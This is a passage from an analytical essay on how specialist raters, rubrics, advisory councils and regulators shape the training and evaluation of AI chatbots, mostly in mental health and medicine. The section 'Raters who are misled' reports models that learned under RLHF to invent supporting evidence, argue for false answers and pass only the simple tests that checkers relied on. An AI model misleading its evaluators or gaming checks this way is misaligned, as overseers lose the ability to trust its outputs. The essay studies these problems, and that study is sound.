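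*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary trial in which 15 clinicians rated conversations using an early rubric, with little training in how to apply it. Two clinicians rating the same conversation on the same dimension disagreed 57 per cent of the time.

Spring Health then revised the rubric. In a later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. The items a conversation fails determine its rating on each dimension, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for more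 than two raters. Pairs of clinicians differed on 17 per cent of ratings.

The improvement from 57 to 17 per cent is large, but it can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because the raters, their training and the conversations changed too. The six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, practised together beforehand, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The company also built the test and paid for the study. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) say in *VERA-MH* that going through the rubric question by question made clinicians more consistent. A fair test would have the same clinicians rate the same conversations with both rubrics.

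In 63 of the 229 pairs that differed, the two clinicians chose opposite ends of the scale, one "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This can happen because the most serious failure determines the whole rating. For example, the rubric requires a chatbot to encourage the user both to get professional help and to turn to someone they trust. If a chatbot recommends a therapist and adds that it can help to talk to people, one clinician may think this meets both requirements and choose "best practice", while another may think it fails the second and choose "high potential for harm".

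VERA-MH's rubric also takes a position on the dispute between A and C. It rates a chatbot that doesn't remind users that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". C might find this too mild and A might find it unnecessary, but both could apply it. An alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that clinicians can apply a policy consistently, but not that they would have chosen it. Spring Health wrote the rubric with practising clinicians and suicide-prevention experts. The company invited comments for 60 days from groups that included people with experience of mental illness, and decided which comments to adopt.

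### An answer that nobody prefers

If raters want different things and the developer averages their marks, the answer with the highest average can be one that none of them would have chosen. Suppose three raters mark three replies to a distressed user: a directive one with instructions to call a crisis line now, an engaging one meant to keep the user talking, and a bland one with a little of both. The bland reply could have the highest average even if no rater ranked it first.

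| | Directive | Engaging | Bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The bland reply has the highest average rating, although it is nobody's first choice. A model trained to maximise the average rating would learn to write bland replies.

The result changes if the developer asks the same raters to compare replies. Raters 2 and 3 both prefer the engaging reply to each of the others, so it wins both comparisons by two votes to one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data and evenly chosen pairs, a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to one of the others. Here the count is 0.67 for the engaging reply, 0.50 for the bland one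 and 0.33 for the directive one. A model fitted to the raters' marks would instead rank the replies by their average marks. The developer's choice of question therefore decides which reply wins.

Neither method is always better. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Rater 1 may have given the engaging reply a 1 because it seemed dangerous, and a comparison would lose that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

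Averages take strength of feeling into account, but only if raters use the scale in the same way. They also give raters a reason to exaggerate. If Rater 2 gave the bland reply a 1 instead of 3.5, its average would drop to 2.67 and the engaging reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

Jafari and colleagues object that averaging experts' marks produces a compromise that matches no expert's idea of good care. The bland reply is such a compromise, but it may still be the right one to give. When a chatbot has no information about who is reading, it could be sensible to give the reply that no rater marks below 3.5. The problem is that a developer can end up with this policy just by averaging the marks, without anybody having considered it.

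### Who has to decide

There are several other ways to handle the disagreement. Each leaves a decision that the ratings can't make.

| Remedy | What it does in the example | What remains to decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| More context | Raters 1 and 2 may agree once they know more about the user | Which details the chatbot should ask for or assume | The developer, though users choose what to reveal |
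| Separate dimensions | Shows whether the raters see different qualities or only weigh them differently | How much safety counts against warmth | Whoever sets the weights, usually the developer |
| A chosen jury | Makes the directive or the engaging reply win, depending on its members | Who sits on it, and in what proportion | Whoever selects the jury |
| Keeping the spread | Records that the engaging reply got marks from 1 to 5 and the bland one only 3.5 | What to do when raters are far apart | The developer |
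| A declared policy | Selects whichever reply the policy requires | What the policy says | A named body, which may be the developer |

Giving raters more context is the natural first step, because it could remove disagreements that aren't about values. A developer could test this cheaply by giving the same psychiatrists the same answers with a fuller description of each user. But users leave things out, and a model trained on detailed descriptions may learn to rely on facts it won't have. The model could instead learn to ask for missing facts, though specialists don't always agree on when it should. Of the seven groups of criteria in HealthBench, physicians disagreed most often on the group about seeking context, at 30 per cent.

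Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, but raters don't always judge the qualities independently. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that a single overall impression determined both. Rater C's had a correlation of only 0.05. Jafari and colleagues advise developers to measure agreement on each quality first and to average the ratings only where agreement is adequate. Where agreement is too low, someone has to choose between the raters' standards.

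Jury learning makes the choice of people explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new online comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then repeatedly fills the seats with suitable annotators, predicts their ratings and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the system's classification of comments as toxic or not changed in 14 per cent of cases. In the example above, a jury with two members like Rater 1 and one like Rater 2 would give the directive reply the highest average, at 3.67. A jury with one member like Rater 1 and two like Rater 2 would give the engaging reply the highest average.

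Nobody has shown that this jury system works for clinical outlooks. It needs many ratings from many annotators, and a jury drawn from three psychiatrists would have one person to represent each view. It also gives great power to whoever picks the jury. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they rate anything, which would at least let others see which outlooks a jury represented. The operator of a crisis line could then favour clinicians whose approach suits callers in immediate danger. A general-purpose assistant offers no such basis for choosing, because its next user may be in crisis or only curious.

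A developer can also estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do. The range is wide when raters disagree. They tested this method on comparisons Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. In the example, however, the same penalty would favour the bland reply even more, since it is the only one on which the raters agree. Jafari and colleagues would use wide disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. That seems sensible for suicide and psychosis, provided somebody is available to do the review.

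With a declared policy, the developer publishes a rule such as "ask directly about suicidal thoughts, then give a crisis line", and specialists judge whether answers follow it. Any such rule will suit some users badly. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may leave someone in acute danger without professional help. Psychiatrists can supply evidence about both risks. The developer can weigh those risks itself and say so, or leave the decision to a panel that includes patients. Either way, a psychiatrist who shared C's view could argue against the policy directly, which would probably achieve more than scoring 332 answers a 2.

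## Rating models that answer better than the raters

The physicians who rate a chatbot's replies may no longer be able to write better ones themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of physicians with GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to all free ChatGPT users. One group of physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those replies with those of GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs than the physicians who wrote replies, and less often failed to ask for context it needed.

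OpenAI had reported a similar result in April from HealthBench Professional, its test of clinical consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians, again with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. On its own, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, so more than two thirds of the lead appeared only in the clinical version, which can search medical literature. About a third of the test cases came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which, if anything, should have favoured the physicians. A short, correct answer loses points for everything else the criteria reward, so a score of 43.7 doesn't mean the physicians were wrong more than half the time.

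OpenAI built both tests and ran them on its own models. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional and did the rating in June. A company's involvement can matter even when doctors do the rating. JMIR, a publisher of digital-health research, describes two studies that compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, and reached opposite results. OpenEvidence helped collect the data for the study it won and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

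Outside researchers have since run HealthBench Professional on newer models. In *InclusionMed* (2026), by university and industry researchers, GPT-6 Astra's scores in six specialties ranged from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. The median score of the ten leading models was lowest in psychiatry, at 49.4. These models were also weakest on criteria about gathering information and clarifying the question, where the median model earned 66 per cent of the available credit.

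### Four abilities that come apart

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what her father can take for back pain while he is on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A doctor could write a reply or choose the better of two. A doctor could also notice that a fluent, sensible reply recommends a painkiller that might make him bleed, or say what the reply should achieve, such as helping the father sleep through the night or getting him an appointment to find out why his back hurts. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and the two OpenAI tests mainly measure how well people write or choose replies.

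| Ability | OpenAI's comparison of June 2026 | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer | Tested | Tested |
| Recognising a better answer | Assumed, because the panel's ratings are the result | Not tested, because the criteria decide the score |
| Finding a hidden error | Counts only errors that the panel noticed | Counts only errors that a criterion covers |
| Knowing what the answer should achieve | Not tested, because the panel rated a set list of qualities | Not tested, because the criteria already say what to reward |

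The panel's verdict in June is some evidence that physicians can recognise answers they couldn't have written. But people may prefer an answer for its style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies above doctors' for empathy and readability, but found no significant difference in accuracy. OpenAI's panel rated accuracy separately, which helps, but a rater who overlooks an error won't lower the accuracy score for it.

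Scoring against written criteria often misses errors too. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant a single error in otherwise unchanged medical answers, without reference to the criteria. They then used the criteria to score both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged, in 80 per cent of their reviews, that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was the same score for both versions. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original.

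The researchers measured how often the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench reached 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, and a criterion can catch a wrong dose only if it mentions the dose. The models' lead on HealthBench Professional is therefore good evidence that they do what physicians ask for, but weak evidence that they make fewer dangerous mistakes.

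Diagnosis is a firmer test because later findings can show whether a diagnosis was right. In a study reported in April 2026, a model diagnosed real patients better than doctors did, according to NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the model probably would not have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

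### Raters who are misled

Training on people's ratings can itself make errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models and tasks for which they already knew the right answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models that had learned from human judgments. They trained the other to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

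After training, the models gave answers that evaluators approved more often but that were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65 per cent afterwards. The model had learned to choose or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. The programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

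More raters wouldn't necessarily help, because when most raters fall for an error, adding votes makes the majority more likely to accept it. If three evaluators voted on each wrong answer and made independent mistakes, the majority would have accepted 37 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 72 per cent after.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of nearly 4,000 words, so they couldn't have read it all. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and the programming evaluators were college students. A specialist with an hour would surely do better, though some of the data companies' contractors also work to tight deadlines.

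Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in clinics.

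Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. Physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls these results "sobering". Many physicians could get a better answer from the model but didn't benefit from it.

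### Help that improves a rater's judgment

A useful assistant would therefore have to make raters more sceptical when the model is wrong and more trusting when it is right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that attempted this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a number based on the average of three other models' ratings.

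Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue helped, because everyone in that group received both. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will reassure the physician instead of warning them.

Another option is to show raters the evidence an AI system found but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), with general raters who checked facts in 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that matched the most common one. The AI was right 88 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 81 per cent of the time. But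 on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human vote was right 71 per cent of the time and the AI 60 per cent.

Sending only those sentences to human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when the raters could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. This evidence helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they made more mistakes by agreeing with it when it was wrong.

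In a later round, when the raters had more practice and were more accurate without help, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Specialists might resemble the practised raters more than the beginners, though the experiment didn't include specialists.

### Specialists as the check

Specialists can also test whether other people are able to supervise a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) sets out a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ordinary performance is worse than the specialists' but the model has knowledge or skills that the non-specialists lack. It works as follows:

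1. Non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model, using a method such as questioning it at length. The specialists don't help them.
2. Specialists then examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
3. The researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment, aiming to close the gap.

If non-specialists can get nearly the same result as specialists, the method might also work where no specialist is good enough. In the first experiment, people who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than they or the model did alone.

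Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed that experiment's data and proposed a simpler explanation: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows 30 answers and guesses the rest, which gives about 47 right. The model gets 70 right, including 21 of the 30 that the person knows. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right together, without the person detecting any error on a question they couldn't already answer. If the model's 70 right answers included all 30 that the person knows, the two together would do no better than the model alone.

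On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits the simpler explanation, though people may also talk longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They chose questions that most participants would find difficult and told participants that the model was usually right. Neither method they tested had an overall advantage. Reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong, but in the second experiment, online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when they were false.

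Sandwiching needs specialists who can reliably judge the result, and fewer can do this when the model outperforms them. A later version, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), still relies on an expert to evaluate the final work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead combines specialists who each know part of the answer. It uses complementary labels, which mark a particular answer as wrong without giving the right one.

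Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses. The developer picks one at random and asks a specialist in that disease whether the patient has it. When the specialist rules it out, the developer checks whether the model had chosen it. A wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out diagnosis one time in three, on average, so

accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of the model's answers that specialists ruled out)

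If specialists rule out 5 per cent of the model's answers in this way, its accuracy is about 85 per cent. The specialists don't have to diagnose anyone, but the estimate is less precise than one from full diagnoses. The method also requires specialists who are right when they rule an option out, and a fixed list of options, so it wouldn't work for an open-ended reply about back pain.

### Auditors, or a weaker signal

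Specialists' ratings may be losing their value for training. Suppose each specialist can identify the better of two answers 75 per cent of the time. If they err independently, a majority of nine will be right about 95 per cent of the time. If the answers improve until each specialist is right only 55 per cent of the time, reaching the same reliability takes about 270 specialists. Specialists' edits can lose value too. According to an earlier report in The Decoder, physicians in OpenAI's original HealthBench study could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but could no longer do so with answers from April 2025 models.

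The other conclusion is that specialists should audit the hard cases and set the aims. Jain and colleagues' results support auditing the hard cases, because people did better than the AI where it was unsure. But their figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in sentences where its confidence was high, which no person in the combined system would have seen. A developer that relies on auditing should therefore also have specialists check a random sample of the confident answers.

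Random checks are tedious when errors are rare. Before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors rated 99.6 per cent of responses safe and accurate across 6,924 conversations, so an auditor might read about 250 good answers for each bad one. Auditors may also go back to doing the task themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants assigned to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading every test themselves. With experience, they turned to borderline cases, unusual answers, and tests with full marks or none.

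Review can still be very effective. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. Automatic searches could help an auditor decide where to look. When Farrow and colleagues checked each claim against web sources, they flagged about 78 per cent of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed. But they also flagged claims in 55 per cent of the original answers, so someone would still need to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

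The case for letting specialists set the aims looks stronger, partly because doctors edit even answers they already consider good. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts were often rated as highly as clinicians' own replies or higher, yet doctors in real clinics seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use before sending them. The doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) found most answers correct, but shortened them, made them sound more natural and changed timelines to match their own practice. These edits are evidence of what the doctors wanted the answers to achieve, which a developer will miss if it treats them only as factual corrections.

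OpenAI evidently still considers specialists' judgment worth paying for, since its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 responses. A physician who explains that a reply should start with a question about the patient's medicines has given guidance that applies to many conversations, even if the model would write the rest of the reply better.

What a computer can check and what people must judge differ between fields. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof that no human rater could follow, but a mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists, and a lawyer can judge whether it supports the argument. But somebody has to ask the client whether they would accept a smaller settlement to avoid two more years in court, because neither the program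 nor the lawyer can tell that from the documents.

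## Who can change the objective

A psychiatrist who thinks a developer is training its chatbot towards the wrong goal can rate its replies poorly, complain to a project manager or quit, but none of these forces the developer to change the goal. A specialist's power depends on what happens after they object.

| Degree of power | What happens when a specialist objects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying judgments | The developer pools the objection with everyone else's ratings | Psychiatrists who rate a chatbot's replies |
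| Advising | The developer hears the objection and can go ahead anyway | A company's council of outside experts |
| Having to approve | The plan stops until the developer changes it enough | Officials who must authorise a medical device before its maker can sell it |
| Deciding | The specialist picks a different plan | Radiologists who run a department and choose its software |

People who can only approve or reject a plan have much less power than people who decide, because somebody else chooses what to propose. Suppose a chatbot's caution with distressed users is set on a scale from 0 to 10 and is now at 2. A panel of psychiatrists wants it at 6 and will approve any change that brings it closer to 6. The table shows where the setting ends up.

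| | Developer wants 1 | Developer wants 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel advises but fails to persuade | 1 | 3 |
| Panel must approve | 2 | 3 |
| Panel decides | 6 | 6 |

If changes need the panel's approval, the panel can stop the chatbot from becoming less cautious, but it can't get the setting anywhere near 6. It could reject 3 and hold out for 5, but that works only if the developer badly needs a change.

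The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, was about to join it in September 2026. Both are AI specialists. The committee could presumably hold back a model that treats suicidal users badly, but blocking a release gives it much less control than choosing what the model learns would.

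### Clinicians and the company's guides

The clinicians who worked on ChatGPT's mental-health update in October 2025 mostly supplied judgments, and some also gave advice. They belonged to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, then a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them did one or more of the following: wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated how safe replies were, or commented on the company's general approach.

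OpenAI defined the problem before outside experts reviewed its definitions. It started with psychosis and mania because these are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and the clinicians it consulted agreed. A clinician who thought eating disorders should come first could have argued for that, but the company set the order.

The definitions matter most where a clinician's interests and the company's might differ. OpenAI's guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Clinicians can advise on this definition, but OpenAI decides what it is. The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment. A broader definition would raise that number and mean training ChatGPT to discourage more of the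 use on which OpenAI's business depends.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Area | Fewer undesired replies, as rated by clinicians | Replies that followed the guides in automated tests | Estimated fall in replies that broke the guides in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
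| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% before, 97% after | 80% |

The clinicians' figures compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the gap between the columns doesn't mean that the clinicians saw less improvement than the automated tests measured. The test conversations were also chosen to be hard, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer bad replies.

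The automated tests and the estimates from real use both count a reply as good if it follows OpenAI's guides. If a guide is wrong about how to talk to someone with delusions, a model that follows it perfectly will still score 100 per cent. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, to the extent that they used their own judgment instead of the guides. Some outside evidence comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had earlier studied heavy ChatGPT users with OpenAI. They found that the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's website.

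The clinicians' modest agreement, 71 to 77 per cent, doesn't undermine the finding that the model improved, because random mistakes would have made the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose undesired replies really fell from 40 to 10 per cent, and each clinician misjudged 15 per cent of replies at random, which would produce agreement of about 75 per cent. The clinicians would then report a fall from 43 to 22 per cent, a reduction of about half instead of three quarters.

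Disagreement does give the developer more freedom, however. OpenAI says that measuring it helps the company align the model with "sound clinical judgment". But when two clinicians differ over a reply, somebody has to decide whose judgment is sound, and the company can find a qualified person to support either answer. Once the company writes its choice into a guide, the automated test counts that choice as correct, and the score no longer shows the disagreement.

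OpenAI can also change the guides. It warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these because its guides and tools would keep changing. It has good reasons to revise the guides, since early mistakes would otherwise remain. A fixed set of conversations, rated by clinicians who had no part in writing the guides, would let outsiders tell whether a better score came from a better model or an easier test.

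Even a company's own researchers may only be advisers. Because of the earlier study of heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected.

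### The council and the erotic mode

In 2025 OpenAI also began to consult a smaller group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it asked them to help "define and measure well-being", which is close to helping choose an objective, but added that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". It repeated this on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which introduced the group.

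Some of the group's advice had a clear effect. When OpenAI developed parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of those messages. The company had already decided to build the controls and wanted help doing it well.

OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations raised the question of whether to build a feature at all. Hours after the company presented its council of wellbeing advisors, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the council unanimously opposed the plan when the company gave it an update in January 2026. Members argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot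 and that minors would gain access. One member cited users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT and said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

The council was right to worry about minors. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but at one point its system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites the same report. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults, although many would never have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none is foolproof.

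At the start of March, OpenAI postponed the feature to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, as the Financial Times first reported. OpenAI told the newspaper it wanted to do long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The feature still had no launch date on 6 September, when the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

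The outcome was close to what the council wanted, but it's hard to know how much the council influenced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a large reputational risk. Employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Engineers who trained models on sexual material found that the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. OpenAI's stated reason for its research, the effect of emotional attachments, was also the council's first concern, so the advice may have had some influence. But the company kept working on the feature for about two months after the council unanimously objected, and the council's remit gave it no power to stop a launch.

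The public learned of the objection from a newspaper, but OpenAI sometimes publicizes council members' approval itself. In May 2026 it launched a feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user seems to be at risk of self-harm, and its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a council member who found the feature encouraging. The quotation isn't false, but a company that publishes its advisers' praise and keeps their objections private can seem more bound by their advice than it is, which is a mild form of what Coyne calls misattribution.

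### Advisers who publish their advice

In 2026 OpenAI approached several leading mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, because it had many new results from an internal model and wanted to know how to release them. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and publish their recommendations. They say they have no decision-making power at any AI company.

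AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that continue, it recommends that they disclose the prompts, time and cost behind each result, say how many similar problems the model failed to solve, have proofs checked by computer where possible, and pay for the work of understanding them.

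A week later OpenAI released its manuscripts. A separate body, the Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), accused the company of ignoring the group's "central premise". That is a little unfair to the release, because the model had produced many of the results before the group gave any advice, and most of the advice was about how to release such results. The criticism applies much better to what happened on 18 October, when OpenAI's model proved another major conjecture nearly three weeks after the group had asked companies to stop.

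OpenAI did change how it releases results. For the next batch, it asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to study the new work, and those experts advised on three release strategies, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. So the mathematicians, like the well-being council, had more influence over how OpenAI acted than over whether it acted. Anybody can compare AGMAI's advice with what OpenAI did, while the council's members needed a journalist to make their advice public.

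### What a published document binds

A developer can also limit itself by publishing a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". Since 29 October 2026, OpenAI has organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

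According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the limits and trains models to respect them. Companies that build products on the models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within whatever those companies allow. A hospital that builds a service on ChatGPT's models can therefore choose what instructions to give them, but it can't change OpenAI's limits.

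Under OpenAI's published standard, care includes following relevant professional norms, which gives specialists a useful argument. A pharmacist who finds that ChatGPT gives doses without asking about kidney disease can argue that it falls short of that standard, which is easier than arguing about a reward the pharmacist has never seen. But OpenAI decides which norms are relevant, and training requires a measurable version of care. Someone still has to decide, for example, how many points a rubric gives for urgent referral.

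OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. The document therefore describes an aim as well as existing behaviour. OpenAI can also change that aim, and in the October update it dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

Anthropic's constitution has a more direct role in training, because Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank answers. But Anthropic can rewrite it, and outside experts who comment on drafts only advise. Critics can at least quote either company's document when a model departs from it, and each company has to make any changes in public.

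### What regulators can require

Regulators can stop a product. In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that diagnoses disease. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency asked manufacturers to explain how they established their reference standard. If clinicians supplied it, the manufacturer should describe the instructions given to the clinicians, how much their assessments varied, and how it settled disagreements between them. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that can't provide this information may struggle to get its product authorised.

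This gives specialists' labels a weight they lack in an ordinary training run. If three graders all missed the same tiny lesions, for example, an FDA reviewer could ask why the manufacturer treated their vote as correct. The FDA can also require a new application for a significant change to an authorised device, unless it has already approved a plan for such changes.

The FDA evaluates an algorithm for the use its manufacturer proposes. It can ask whether the algorithm grades knee arthritis as well as radiologists do, but it can't order the company to build one that predicts patients' pain instead. Developers of general-purpose chatbots mostly avoid FDA review by not marketing them for diagnosis or treatment, even though people use them for both.

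The European Union's AI Act addresses the objective more directly. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must manage how they annotate and label data, and must examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also state in their technical documentation what the system "is designed to optimise for". If these rules had applied to the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, its developer would have had to record that it was using spending to represent a patient's need for care, and somebody might have questioned that choice earlier.

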